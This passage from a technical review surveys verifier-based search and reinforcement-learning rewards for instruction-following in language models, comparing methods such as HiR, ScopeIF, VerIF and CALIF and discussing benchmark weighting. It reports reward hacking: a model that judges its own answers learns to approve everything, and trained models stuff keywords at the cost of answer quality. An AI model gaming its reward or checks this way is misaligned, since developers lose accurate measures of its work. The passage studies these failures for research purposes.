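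Separate checkers offer some protection against accepting answers that break several constraints. If each checker wrongly accepts 5% of violations and their errors are independent, an answer that breaks two constraints passes all the checks only 0.25% of the time. The main risk is answers that break a single constraint, which pass 5% of the time.

The limit can be much lower when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose the model is correct 57% of the time on a tenth of the prompts and never correct on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 5.7%, and 55% of the answers accepted on the first draw are correct. But if the search continues until every prompt has an accepted answer, all the prompts the model never solves end with a wrong one, so fewer than 10% of the final answers are correct.

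An answer that passes only after many failures therefore deserves more suspicion. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), the chance that an accepted answer is wrong equals the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, divided by the share of all answers that are accepted. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and only about 5% of all answers pass, nearly all the accepted answers could be wrong. Human experts confirmed the pattern on mathematics problems, where accepted answers were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts.

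In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same effect in programming. They used the original tests from two benchmarks as the checker, then ran far more extensive tests on the accepted programs. Programs accepted from weaker models were wrong more often. Some of these models couldn't match a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited draws.

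A wrong program can also do harm, so Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, deducted points for a wrong one and gave zero for no answer. With a four-point penalty, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if the draws cost nothing. In the example with equally hard prompts, any penalty above 1.2 points would make not answering the better choice.

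A checker's error rate also depends on the model that writes the answers. Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, not the share of wrong programs that were accepted. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, then at Iyengar's rates about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The strong model's share would be lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger fraction of them.

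Using more judges doesn't always help. On a set of mathematics problems, one randomly chosen language-model judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers, and a majority vote of nine such judgments accepted 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges in the pool. On a set of science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, using nine judgments instead of one raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 draws.

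A checker's errors can do more damage when it guides the steps of a search. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu et al., 2025) studied searches in which a trained model scored partial solutions. These searches beat resampling with few samples but fell behind as the number of samples grew. The scoring models sometimes misranked solutions and discarded every path that led to a correct answer.

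## Training experiments with partial and all-or-nothing rewards

A search uses checkers to find a better answer to one prompt, and the model itself stays the same. Training uses the verdicts to adjust the model's parameters, so that its first answer to a new prompt is more likely to pass. The usual approach is reinforcement learning, and most of the experiments below use a form of it called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight or 16, and the checkers give each one a reward. A program then compares each reward with the group's average:

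$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+\epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer *i*, the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. Training makes every token of an answer slightly more likely if the advantage is positive and slightly less likely if it is negative. An extra penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting version.

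The model learns only from differences in reward between answers in the same group. Suppose it meets every constraint in 5% of its answers. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a group of eight contains no success 66% of the time (0.95⁸). All eight answers then score zero, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Groups of 16 reduce the share of groups with no success to 44% but require twice as many answers. This sparse-reward problem is worst on the prompts where the model has the most to learn. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no success.

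A partial reward nearly always gives at least some answers in the group different scores. If the 5% success rate came from eight independent constraints, the model would meet each one 69% of the time, and eight answers would almost never all meet the same number of constraints.

### What a partial reward can't distinguish

In the essay example at the start, one answer used the banned letter "e" and another left out "carbon". Both met three of four constraints, so both get a partial reward of 0.75. If the rest of the group does worse, training makes every word of both essays more likely, including "storage", the word that broke the ban. The model can still learn each constraint over many groups, because essays without an "e" score higher on average, other things being equal. But it learns slowly because the comparisons are noisy. Researchers call this problem reward ambiguity.

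A partial reward can also give nearly full credit to answers that fail. An answer that meets seven of eight constraints gets a reward of 0.875, and if it is the best in its group, training reinforces it even though the user can't accept it. The average partial reward on prompts with the same number of constraints equals the constraint pass rate, which can be the same for models with very different all-pass rates.

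Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, call the difference between partial and all-or-nothing rewards the relaxation gap, and work out when it matters. They compare a partial reward, based on a model's judgment of each constraint, with a reward based on a single verdict on the whole answer. They measure how far each one takes training from the update that a perfect all-or-nothing reward would produce. If an answer meets three of four constraints, the partial reward is 0.75 even with perfect judgments, while the ideal reward is 0, which gives a squared error of 0.56. A judge of whole answers that wrongly accepts 20% of such cases has an average squared error of 0.20. For an answer that meets one of the four, the partial reward's squared error is 0.06, so it comes closer to the ideal.

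By this measure, partial credit does the most harm on near misses. But the measure assumes that the all-or-nothing update is ideal. With exact checkers, an all-or-nothing reward has no error, yet it can still leave most groups without a training signal. Training runs are needed to determine which problem does more harm.

### Opposite results on the same data

Two sets of runs started from the same, or nearly the same, three models and used the same training data, HiR-16K, which has 16,000 prompts with more than five constraints each. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that the partial reward did better in 17 of 21 comparisons, but in *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) the all-or-nothing reward did better in 15 of 21. The table gives all-pass rates on IFEval and IFBench.

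| Starting model and benchmark | Zhang and colleagues: all-or-nothing | Partial | *Rubrics to Tokens*: all-or-nothing | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 77.6% | 79.1% | 76.2% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFBench | 25.3% | 26.6% | 24.2% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 76.2% | 77.3% | 79.7% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFBench | 31.1% | 31.6% | 32.0% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, IFEval | 85.0% | 85.8% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
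| Qwen3 4B, IFBench | 34.1% | 36.9% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Each count of 21 rests on only three starting models, so it is much weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments. The two teams also used different training algorithms and different versions of the model that judged the constraints code couldn't check. *Rubrics to Tokens* reports that Llama's success rate fell sharply during training with the partial reward, and attributes this to reward ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues' Llama run with the same kind of reward had no such collapse, so the reward can't be the only cause. The collapse also doesn't fully explain the all-or-nothing reward's advantage, since that reward did better in all seven comparisons with Qwen2.5 too.

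A third comparison, in *ScopeIF* (2026), favors partial rewards. Wen, Niu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on a different set of difficult prompts. Averaged over four benchmarks, the partial reward beat the all-or-nothing one by 2.7 points with the 4B model and 3.9 with the 8B model. Model developers haven't agreed on which reward to use either. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training assistants, rewards an answer only if it meets every condition. Its data include 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints checked by code.

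### HiR: changing the prompt to fit the answer

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), keeps the all-or-nothing reward but creates more successful examples. Suppose a prompt asks for a short essay with three paragraphs, no letter "e" and the word "carbon", and the answer breaks only the "carbon" constraint. HiR removes that constraint from the prompt and adds the new prompt and the same answer to the training data with a reward of 1. The original prompt and answer stay in the data with a reward of 0. The training data therefore contains the same answer with two different rewards, under prompts that differ only in the constraint it broke.

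HiR doesn't reuse every failure. From each group of six answers it picks the two failed ones with the highest score:

$$F(y)=F_{\text{div}}(y)+\lambda F_{\text{int}}(y),\qquad \lambda=2\times1.05^{\,s}$$

$F_{\text{div}}$ measures how uncertain the model was while writing the answer, $F_{\text{int}}$ is the share of constraints met, and *s* is the training step. Early in training, HiR favors unusual answers, and later it favors those that came close to meeting every constraint.

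HiR beat the partial reward in all 21 comparisons, by 3.2 points on average. On IFBench it raised Qwen3 4B from 36.9% to 40.5%. When Zhang and colleagues picked the failures at random instead, about 60% of the average gain remained, so most of the benefit comes from rewriting the prompts. However, the rewritten prompts contain only constraints the model has already met. If no answer meets a particular constraint, HiR can show the model that its answers break that constraint, but can't give it an example of a correct answer.

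### ScopeIF: grading near misses

Like Vasileva's closeness scores, ScopeIF's rewards reflect how badly an answer misses a constraint. The method breaks each constraint into a scope (such as every sentence), a target (the number of words) and a permitted range (up to 12), then measures how far each part of the answer falls outside the range. If *d* is this distance and *s* is a typical size for that quantity, the part scores $e^{-3d/s}$. The constraint's score, *g*, is the geometric mean of the parts' scores.

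For example, if the limit is 100 words and *s* is also 100, a text of 102 words scores 0.94 and a text of 200 words scores 0.05. Simply averaging such scores would create a new problem, because two narrow misses could earn more than one constraint fully met. ScopeIF avoids this by adding the average score of the unmet constraints only once:

$$R=\frac{1}{k}\Big(m+\frac{1}{k-m}\sum_{i\ \text{unmet}} g_i\Big)$$

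Here *k* is the number of constraints and *m* is the number met. If an answer meets all of them, the second term is zero and *R* is 1. Since the average in the second term is below 1, an answer that meets more constraints always gets a higher reward.

| Answer to a prompt with four constraints | Partial reward | Average of graded scores | ScopeIF's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two met, two narrow misses (0.94 each) | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
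| Three met, one bad miss (0.05) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Three met, one narrow miss (0.94) | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All four met | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On Wen and colleagues' own test set, Qwen3 8B's all-pass rate rose from 7.2% to 14.2% with the all-or-nothing reward, 17.7% with the partial reward and 19.6% with ScopeIF. Removing ScopeIF's step for each constraint met lowered the rate to 16.0%, although the model still met slightly more individual constraints than the one trained on the partial reward (62.2% against 61.9%). The gain in all-pass rate with ScopeIF is surprising, because ScopeIF gives a narrow miss even more credit than the partial reward does. The likely reason is that fewer answers receive identical rewards. Wen and colleagues found that the share of tied answer pairs was much lower with the partial reward than with the all-or-nothing one, and lower again with ScopeIF.

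The model that judged this test set also supplied the training rewards, so the trained models may have learned some of its tendencies. IFBench scores responses with independent code, and there ScopeIF beat the partial reward by 1.7 points for the 4B model and 2.7 for the 8B model. With 300 prompts, each score has a standard error of almost three points.

The training prompts mattered more than the choice between these two rewards. Qwen3 4B scored 48.0% on IFBench when trained on Wen and colleagues' prompts with an ordinary partial reward, and 41.7% when trained with HiR on HiR's own prompts. HiR scored slightly higher on IFEval, which has simpler constraints.

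### Rubrics to Tokens: credit within the answer

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *Rubrics to Tokens* adds a second model that predicts how relevant each token is to whether the answer meets each constraint. If a prompt bans the word "ride" and the answer contains it, the predicted relevance is high around that word and near zero elsewhere.

To train this model, the team needed answers that break a constraint in a known place. They asked a language model to spoil good answers with as few changes as possible, or withheld one constraint while it wrote. A strong model then marked the relevant passages. During reinforcement learning, each token gets its relevance as a reward if the answer meets the constraint, and minus its relevance if it doesn't. The method standardizes these values within the answer, averages them over the constraints and adds half the result to the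 usual advantage:

$$A_{\text{total}}=A_{\text{answer}}+0.5\,A_{\text{token}}$$

In the example, this makes "ride" much less likely and the other words slightly more likely. Across four benchmarks and three models, the method raised scores by an average of 1.8 points when combined with the all-or-nothing reward and 3.2 points when combined with the partial one. About half of the larger gain came from the Llama model, whose training had become unstable with the partial reward alone. The extra model made training 8.5% more expensive.

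Assigning credit to the wrong words can make a model worse. When the team gave the tokens random weights, Qwen3 4B's all-pass rate on IFEval fell to 70.4%, from 83.4% before any training. Some violations also can't be traced to particular words. If an answer should be all capitals, every token is equally relevant, so standardizing leaves almost no signal. If a required word is missing, it has no tokens to weight. The method should help most where a violation has a definite location, though the published results don't separate constraints in this way.

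### MDP-GRPO: problems with the group average

*MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the trouble with partial rewards to the formula for the advantage. Suppose seven answers in a group meet five of six constraints and the eighth meets all six. The rewards differ by only 0.17, but dividing by the group's small standard deviation gives the best answer an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. A group in which seven answers meet no constraints and one meets a single constraint produces the same advantages, though the model is doing far worse. If all eight answers meet the same number of constraints, every advantage is zero, even if every answer fails.

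MDP-GRPO makes three main changes:

1. It draws the answers in a group at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. This makes identical scores less common.
2. It adds a fixed point of comparison, an imaginary answer that meets each constraint half the time. With *C* constraints and a partial reward *r*, the second advantage is $\delta=2\sqrt{C}\,(r-0.5)$. It counts for 20% of the total, and the ordinary advantage for 80%.
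3. It passes both advantages through a curve that limits them to between −2 and 1.25, so that one unusual group can't cause a huge update and failures weigh more than successes.

An optional fourth change penalizes drift from the starting model more strongly when the advantage is negative.

The fixed comparison gives a signal even when every answer has the same score, but that signal can be wrong. If all eight answers meet three of four constraints, δ is +1 for each, so training reinforces answers that fail a constraint. The table shows all-pass rates with groups of eight.

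| Training | Gemma 2 2B: IFEval | Own test set | FollowBench | Llama 3.2 3B: IFEval | Own test set | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 18.8% | 52.9% | 46.8% | 20.8% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 62.4% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 58.5% | 24.8% | 58.9% |
| With changes 2 and 3 | 64.3% | 33.4% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 25.4% | 59.2% |
| Full method | 64.1% | 32.8% | 57.4% | 59.8% | 25.2% | 59.1% |

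Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement on IFEval and the team's own test set, and the full method adds another 0.2 to 4.2 points. Adding mixed temperatures to the other two changes lowered all six scores slightly, but raised all six when the groups had four responses. This fits the purpose of mixing temperatures, since smaller groups are more likely to contain only identical scores. The models are small, and the gains on Llama are slight.

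### Code, a model or both as the source of the reward

All of these rewards depend on the checkers' verdicts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, tested how much each kind of checker contributes. Their 22,000 training prompts have 6.2 constraints on average, and about 78% of the constraints need judgment, such as those on style or content. VerIF checks length, format and keywords with code and sends the rest to QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering. The code and the model each give a score of 1 if all the constraints they check are met, and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of the two scores, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1.

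The team then trained the same starting model, Tülu 3 SFT, with parts of the checking removed. Multi-IF tests conversations in several languages, and CFBench covers a broad range of constraints.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| Code and model, each for its own kind | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| Model for every constraint | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70.0% |
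| Model only, for constraints that need judgment | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73.0% |
| Code only, for constraints it can check | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59.0% |

Training with code checks alone gave the worst results and left the model four points lower on CFBench than before training. One reason is that the code didn't check most of the constraints in the training prompts. Adding code checks to the judge helped most on IFEval, where code can check every constraint, and made no clear difference on CFBench. The quality of the judge also mattered. When the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't reason at length, the IFEval score was 76.9%.

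Dash and colleagues separated two kinds of error in model-judged rewards: mistakes in listing a prompt's constraints and mistakes in judging whether an answer meets them. They used prompts whose constraints code could check exactly, so they knew the right verdicts. After 200 training steps with rewards from these exact checks, a 7B model's score on IFEval rose from 73.9% to 87.2%. When GPT-OSS-120B instead judged the answers against the true list of constraints, the 7B model reached 86.6%. When another model had to write the list first, the 7B model reached 84.0%. Mistakes in listing the constraints therefore lowered the score more than mistakes in judging them.

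When Dash and colleagues had a model judge its own answers during training, its IFEval score fell to 55.1% in 400 steps, because it could raise its reward by approving everything. They added labeled examples and a penalty for approving failed answers, which brought the score to 77.0% after 100 steps, still far below the score with an external judge.

### IFBench: do the gains extend to new constraints?

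A model trained on IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint may learn to follow those 25 rather than instructions in general. To test this, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench, which has 58 new kinds of constraint. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires an exact quantity of numbers. Some of the constraints came from users' attempts to constrain models, and the team wrote others to test skills such as counting and copying. They attached one or two constraints to each of 300 unpublished user prompts, and people checked that every combination made sense. In a second version, the model receives an answer and must rewrite it to meet a constraint.

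In 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, though newer models do better. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because they deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, and a model with no special training on IFEval would also score lower on IFBench.

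The IFBench paper's training experiments give more direct evidence of whether gains carry over to new constraints. They used another 29 kinds of constraint written for training, separate from IFBench's 58, and added between five and 25 of IFEval's. Adding IFEval's constraints produced the best IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench, so a model can gain on the constraints it is trained on without gaining much on others.

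Training did transfer to new constraints when the data were varied enough. With both sets of training constraints and a weighted form of partial reward, Tülu 3 8B rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. On IFBench's word-level constraints, such as rules about the letters that words begin with, it rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Several choices affected how far the gains extended:

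- **Constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints gave the best results, although IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two.
- **Range of values.** A model that practiced limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one that had practiced those values. A wider range that included the test values worked as well as the exact test range, and often better.
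- **Kinds of constraint.** Leaving out length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores most. Leaving out letter case or format made little difference.
- **Prompts and conversations.** A mixture of single prompts and rewriting tasks raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 45.9% to 54.8% on single prompts, compared with training on single prompts alone.

The team also compared GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Starting from the same model, GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO 79.7%, but on IFBench the difference was only 1.3 points. DPO has a similar problem to sparse rewards, because each pair needs one answer that meets every constraint. The team collected answers from five models to build these pairs. Of the cases the models got completely right, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five.

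After training, untuned base models scored higher on IFBench than models already trained as assistants. For Qwen2.5 7B, the base version scored 53.7% and the assistant version 45.9%. The base models also used a format that encouraged them to reason first, so the starting point may not explain the difference. The trained base model did poorly at mathematics, solving only 15.3% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K.

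### The cost in answer quality

In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, the task is to find which discount gives a flower shop the most profit. The response must have at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted sections. The trained model keeps repeating the highlighted keywords and never solves the problem. On AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares general answers, Tülu's score fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

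The team tried adding a reward model, which scores the general quality of an answer. An answer that met at least some constraints gained 1 point if its quality was high and lost 0.5 if it wasn't. This brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6%, but the IFBench score reached only 30%, losing about three-quarters of its gain.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same trade-off in newer models. They trained five versions of Qwen3 and Tülu 3 on IFBench's training data and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each answer served the underlying request, ignoring the constraints. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Some loss is natural, since a constraint can rule out the best answer. But quality also fell by 1.3 points on prompts where the model had met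 the constraints before training, so some of the loss wasn't necessary to meet them.

Their remedy, CALIF, uses the starting model to estimate whether an answer still fits the request. It measures ℓ, the average log-probability that the starting model gives to the answer's tokens when it sees the request without the constraints. Before training, the starting model writes one answer with the constraints and one without, and their values, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, mark out an acceptable range. If *r* is the partial reward, the new reward is:

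$$R=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ r+0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } r>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1 \text{ or } r=0\end{cases}$$

The upper limit is needed because repetitive text is easy to predict. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded high probability without a limit, a small Qwen model's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition, and their quality halved.

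With CALIF, quality stayed at 4.6 and the IFBench score rose to 34.6%, an increase a little over 40% as large as the one from ordinary training. CALIF had a clearer advantage on three broader benchmarks, which also cover constraints that code can't check. It improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while ordinary training did so in only 14. The skills from ordinary training carried over to new constraints that code can check, but much less to other instructions.

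## How benchmark detail affects conclusions about methods

Developers often judge a new prompt, repair loop or training reward by one overall score. Opposite effects on different kinds of task can cancel out in that score, and the score also depends on how each kind is weighted. Both problems are easy to see in GraphInstruct, the network-writing benchmark from the feedback experiments above, because Wei and colleagues publish separate scores for six kinds of task.

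### GraphInstruct: six levels behind one score

The benchmark has 800 prompts based on 40 templates. Each prompt asks for a network, written as a list of points and the connections between them. Its six levels differ in the type of requirement, and the team warns against reading them as increasing in difficulty.

Wei and colleagues tested 12 models, 11 of them with four prompting strategies: the bare request, the request with three solved examples from the same level, the request followed by "Let's think step by step", and solved examples that include the reasoning. They collected five answers per prompt, about 180,000 in total. The last three columns of the table give the average change in quality (scored from 0 to 1) compared with the bare request.

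| Level | Sample task | Prompts | Weight | Solved examples | "Step by step" | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Three points | 100 | 5% | −0.016 | +0.007 | −0.025 |
| One constraint | A tree with five points | 200 | 10% | −0.024 | +0.008 | −0.016 |
| Several constraints | Eight points, all linked, three connections each | 200 | 15% | −0.034 | +0.038 | −0.018 |
| Numerical properties | Limits on density and average path length | 150 | 20% | +0.003 | +0.004 | −0.048 |
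| Domain | A social network of ten users | 100 | 25% | +0.069 | −0.007 | +0.049 |
| Editing | Add the fewest connections that give every point three | 50 | 25% | +0.003 | +0.037 | +0.045 |

Solved examples lowered scores by 0.034 on prompts that combine several constraints and raised them by 0.069 on domain tasks. With the benchmark's weights, the overall effect is a gain of 0.010. If every level counted equally, the effect would be almost zero, and if every prompt counted equally, it would be a loss of 0.007. The choice of weights can therefore determine whether solved examples appear to help, make no difference or hurt. The team chose weights that favor the later levels, so one editing prompt counts nearly seven times as much as a prompt with several constraints.

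The score for a level is also an average across models, so it can hide differences between them. Most of the loss where several constraints combine came from GPT-3.5, which lost 0.185, and GPT-4o-mini, which lost 0.158. The other nine models lost 0.005 on average. The team attributes the loss to models copying the structure of the example networks instead of meeting the new constraints. But formatting is at least part of the reason, because with solved examples, the share of answers that the program couldn't read rose from 44% to 59% for GPT-3.5 and from 45% to 56% for GPT-4o-mini.

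Unreadable answers also complicate the benchmark's main finding about models. The gap between the strongest and weakest groups is 0.219 where several constraints combine, compared with 0.057 to 0.122 at the other levels. Wei and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the growing chance of a violation with each added constraint. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are two of the three models in the weakest group, so some of the gap reflects trouble writing a long list in the required format.

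The gain on domain tasks is more consistent because all 11 models improved, but it isn't clear what they got better at. The domain score includes credit for labels on the points and for wording that resembles a reference network. The sample prompt about ten users doesn't ask for labels, and the solved examples come from the same pool of reference networks. GPT-4o already scored 0.930 for following instructions at this level. A perfect score there would have raised its quality by only 0.045, but the solved examples raised it by 0.062, so some of the gain must have come from another part of the score.

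### Turning the failures into a method

The team used these results to build a method that combines three parts. It uses a lookup table to choose a prompting strategy based on the level, the type of constraint and the strength of the model. A repair loop then sends the model a list of the constraints its network fails. For domain tasks, the prompt also includes a handwritten description of a typical network, such as a social network in which people have four to six connections on average.

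For comparison, the team took the best of the four prompting strategies at each level, chosen separately for each model:

| Model | Bare request | Best prompting per level | Combined method | Gain over best prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.752 | 0.805 | 0.855 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.822 | 0.858 | 0.894 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.809 | 0.872 | 0.907 | 0.035 |

The repair loop had almost no effect on domain tasks. Wei and colleagues tried 24 combinations of round limits and feedback detail with GPT-4o-mini, and the model's domain score stayed between 0.750 and 0.754. Solved examples raised the score to 0.798, and the combined method raised it to 0.843.

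The separate parts of the domain score explain why. Models already scored 0.89 to 0.93 for following the instructions, but only 0.05 on average for their text. The repair messages covered the instructions but not the text, so extra rounds couldn't address the weakest part. The team concludes that models need better examples from each domain, perhaps found by searching real networks. The results fit that view, but they would look the same if the scoring rule rewarded labels that neither the prompt nor the feedback mentioned.

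The team also chose the best prompting strategy for each level after seeing the results on all 800 prompts, which inflates this baseline's score. When it chose strategies on some templates and tested them on others, the score fell by 0.04 to 0.06 for the three models. The team therefore estimates the combined method's true advantage at 0.08 to 0.11. But the combined method's lookup table came from results on the same 800 prompts, so that method needs the same test before anyone can make this adjustment.

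### When a method uses the benchmark's own checker

Constraint checks make up 63% to 86% of GraphInstruct's quality score, depending on the level. The repair loop uses the same checks to write its feedback, and it keeps the version of the network that meets the most constraints. The four prompting strategies don't get any check results, so the repair loop's gain of 0.035 to 0.050 includes the benefit of having part of the scoring in advance.

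The team checked whether the method was exploiting the checks. A separate structure score rose along with the constraint score, and the team found no degenerate answers among 50 they inspected by hand. The structure score is weak evidence because nearly every readable network scores close to 1, so it would rise whenever more answers were readable. The inspection is more direct evidence, but a sample of 50 can't rule out exploitation in up to about 6% of answers.

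Using the same checker to select answers and to score them hides the wrong answers it accepts. In the resampling example from the section on search, the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers, and only 54.7% of the final answers were right after up to 100 draws. The same checker would score those final answers at 100%. A second checker with the same error rate but independent errors would score them at about 57%.

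Whether it is fair for a method to use the benchmark's checker depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Anyone can count words or compile a program, so a writing or coding system may reasonably use those checks, as long as competing systems can too. But if a checker contains a hidden solution or unstated rules, such as TravelPlanner's commonsense constraints, its messages can reveal information that the prompt left out.

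*MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of such access directly. In each of its 121 competition problems, the solver must construct a mathematical object with certain properties. One problem is to find a 10 × 10 matrix with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else and a rank of at most 3 (at most three of its rows are independent of each other). A program can easily check these properties, even though finding such a matrix takes insight.

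In the standard test, a model gets up to two messages about formatting errors and none about the mathematics. The formatting messages alone raised o3-mini's accuracy by about 15 points, to 60.5%. When Balunović and colleagues added messages from the true checkers, it reached 66.9%. They call access to those checkers unrealistic and treat the result as an upper limit for a system that writes its own. Early trials suggested that models couldn't write correct checkers for these problems. (AutoPyVerifier later had some success on other tasks, but it needed labeled answers.)

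The extra six points come from a mixture of things, since the messages also gave o3-mini more chances to answer. In a ranking, though, they could easily pass for a better model or method. Even these carefully tested checkers needed repair. The team later dropped five problems and corrected the checkers for five more. (GPT-5 has since scored 82.0%.)

Several changes would make comparisons fairer:

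- **Give the baseline the same checker.** Resampling with the same number of checker calls shows how much a method adds beyond access to the verdicts.
- **Score with a different checker.** Stroebl and colleagues did this for programs, with more extensive tests for the final score.
- **Keep some tasks for the final test.** This prevents a method from adapting to particular prompts, but a faulty checker can still mislead both the search and the final score.
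- **Report the full cost.** This includes checker calls, rejected answers and any computation inside the checker.

GraphInstruct reports that GPT-4o-mini used 436 tokens per valid network with one attempt and 441 with three attempts and no feedback. Three attempts should use about three times as many tokens as one, so the second figure probably leaves out the discarded answers.

### Does a finer score identify the better method?

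A score that is fair to both methods can still be too noisy to tell them apart. Suppose two methods each answer 200 prompts, and each prompt has eight independent constraints. The table shows the difference between the methods on two scores, and the ratio of each difference to its standard error.

| Rates at which the two methods meet each constraint | Difference in constraint pass rate | Size in standard errors | Difference in all-pass rate | Size in standard errors |
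|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 75% | 5.0 points | 3.2 | 4.2 points | 1.6 |
| 95% and 97% | 2.0 points | 2.9 | 12.0 points | 2.7 |

When few answers meet every constraint, the constraint pass rate gives much clearer evidence of a difference between two methods than the all-pass rate, which would need about four times as many prompts to match it. When both methods meet nearly every constraint, the two scores are about equally informative. The constraint pass rate's advantage also shrinks if failures cluster in the same answers, and it disappears if every answer meets all its constraints or none. The constraint pass rate also shows only which method meets more constraints, and that method may not produce more answers that meet all of them.

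Developers often choose a dataset for a large model by training small models on several datasets and seeing which works best. This works only if small models rank the datasets in the same order as large ones would. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 datasets and measured how often small and large models ranked pairs of them in the same order.

They found that neither a wide spread of scores nor a low level of noise was enough to make a benchmark reliable. The ratio of the two was a better guide:

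$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}=\frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|\,/\,\bar m}{\text{sd}(c_1,\dots,c_n)\,/\,\bar c}$$

Here the *m* values are the final scores of different models, and the *c* values are one model's scores at the last *n* saved points in its training. A bar means an average. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often the small models ranked two datasets correctly.

Heineman and colleagues then replaced pass/fail scores with a continuous score based on the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The table shows how often two datasets rank in the same order with 150-million-parameter models as with billion-parameter models. Guessing would get the order right 50% of the time.

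| Benchmark | Usual score | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |

The continuous score did better on 27 of the 30 benchmarks. The largest gains were on mathematics and programming, where small models rarely produce a correct answer. This fits the calculation above, in which the finer score helps most when successes are rare.

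However, the experiment tests probabilities, not the share of constraints met. A prompt with four constraints has only five possible scores, and a weak model may score zero every time. The paper's formula also uses the same score to rank both the small and the large models. The results therefore show that the probability score is consistent across model sizes, but they don't show that it predicts which large model will give more correct answers.

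A breakdown of scores can also show which parts of a benchmark add mostly noise. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios, instead of all 57, improved the ranking of datasets by 2.6 points. Heineman and colleagues suggest that noisy subjects may contain more faulty questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labeling errors were also among the 20 noisiest. But chance alone would put about seven there. Dropping noisy parts can also leave skills that users care about untested.

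### Scores or full records for an automated designer

A program that designs other systems can use more than scores. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code improve the software that builds prompts for a language model, calls the model and reads its answers. For each kind of task, the agent tried about 100 versions on 50 examples, and the final test used a separate set of 50. The agent could read the earlier versions, their scores and a full record of every call to the model.

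In a test on text classification, the amount of detail made a large difference to the best accuracy found during the search:

| What the agent could read | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 41.0% |
| Scores and a written summary | 34.9% |
| Full records | 57.0% |

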